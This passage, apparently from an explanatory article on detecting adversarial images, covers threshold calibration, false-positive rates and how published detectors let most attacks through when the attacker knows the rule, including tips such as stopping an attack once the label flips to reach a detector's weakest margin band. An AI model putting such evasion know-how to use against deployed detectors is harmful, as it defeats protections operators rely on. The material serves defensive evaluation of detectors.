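| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

Resetting the threshold brought every rate back to about 5%, but the detector would miss more attacks wherever the threshold was raised. The operator also needs to be confident that the new calibration images contain no attacks.

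Calibration images with too little variety cause the same problem. A related analysis in the paper covered 12 combinations of dataset and network. It compared each altered image with its original, which a deployed detector can't do. A threshold set only on noisy images flagged 65.6% of cropped images and 54.3% of flipped ones. When the calibration set included noisy, cropped and flipped images, the rates were between 4% and 6%.

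A comparison of two rules should include at least one set of benign images that was not used to set the thresholds, such as photographs from another camera. A rule that reduces false positives on the original images might lose its advantage on the new ones.

### Attackers who know the rule

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that attackers could defeat ten published detectors if they knew how each one worked. The table compares later results for attackers who did and didn't know about the detector. An attack gets through if it fools the classifier and the detector accepts it.

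| Detector | Images | False-positive rate | Got through, attacker unaware | Got through, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | MNIST | 0.9% | 1.1% | 67.4% |
| *A Few Large Shifts* | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.7% | 77% to 79% |
| Bahat and colleagues | ImageNet | 1% | 2% | 100% |
| Bahat and colleagues, lower temperature | ImageNet | 1% | — | 53% |

The table can't be used to rank the detectors because the images, attacks and limits differ too much. But each detector stopped at least 98% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it, and let most through when the attacker did. Starting with an adversarially trained classifier helped a good deal. In *A Few Large Shifts*, the share of attacks by people who knew about the detector that got through fell to about 7% in one test, and was between 17% and 25% in another that used three such classifiers.

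The last row of the table is relevant to top-*k* rules because Bahat and colleagues lowered the softmax temperature, which made the comparison before and after flipping depend mainly on the few highest-ranked classes. Targeted attackers, who aim for a particular wrong label, then succeeded about half as often and had to make much more visible changes. Their largest change to a pixel averaged 51 steps out of 255, compared with 12 for unaware attackers. Aware attackers who would accept any wrong label needed only about 20 steps on average. Concentrating on the top classes may therefore help mainly against targeted attacks.

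A test has to report how often the attack still works, as Kalita and Singh's results show. At a limit of 4/255, the AUROC of their consistency score fell from 0.81 to 0.09 when the attacker gave the most weight to evading it, but the share of attacks that changed the classifier's label also fell, from 98% to 6%. With less weight on evasion, the AUROC was 0.67 and 70% of attacks changed the label, which could be worse for an operator than either extreme. An operator needs to know the share of attacks that both changed the label and passed the detector at a fixed false-positive rate, but Kalita and Singh don't report it.

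A comparison of two rules needs a separate attack for each, because an attack built to beat the label rule may not exploit the weak points of a top-*k* rule. Margin bands also help, since an attacker can aim for the band where a rule misses the largest share of attacks. In the invented table, the label rule does worst above a margin of 5, missing 14% of attacks, while the top-three rule does worst below 0.5, missing 40%. An attacker can reach the band below 0.5 by stopping as soon as the label changes.
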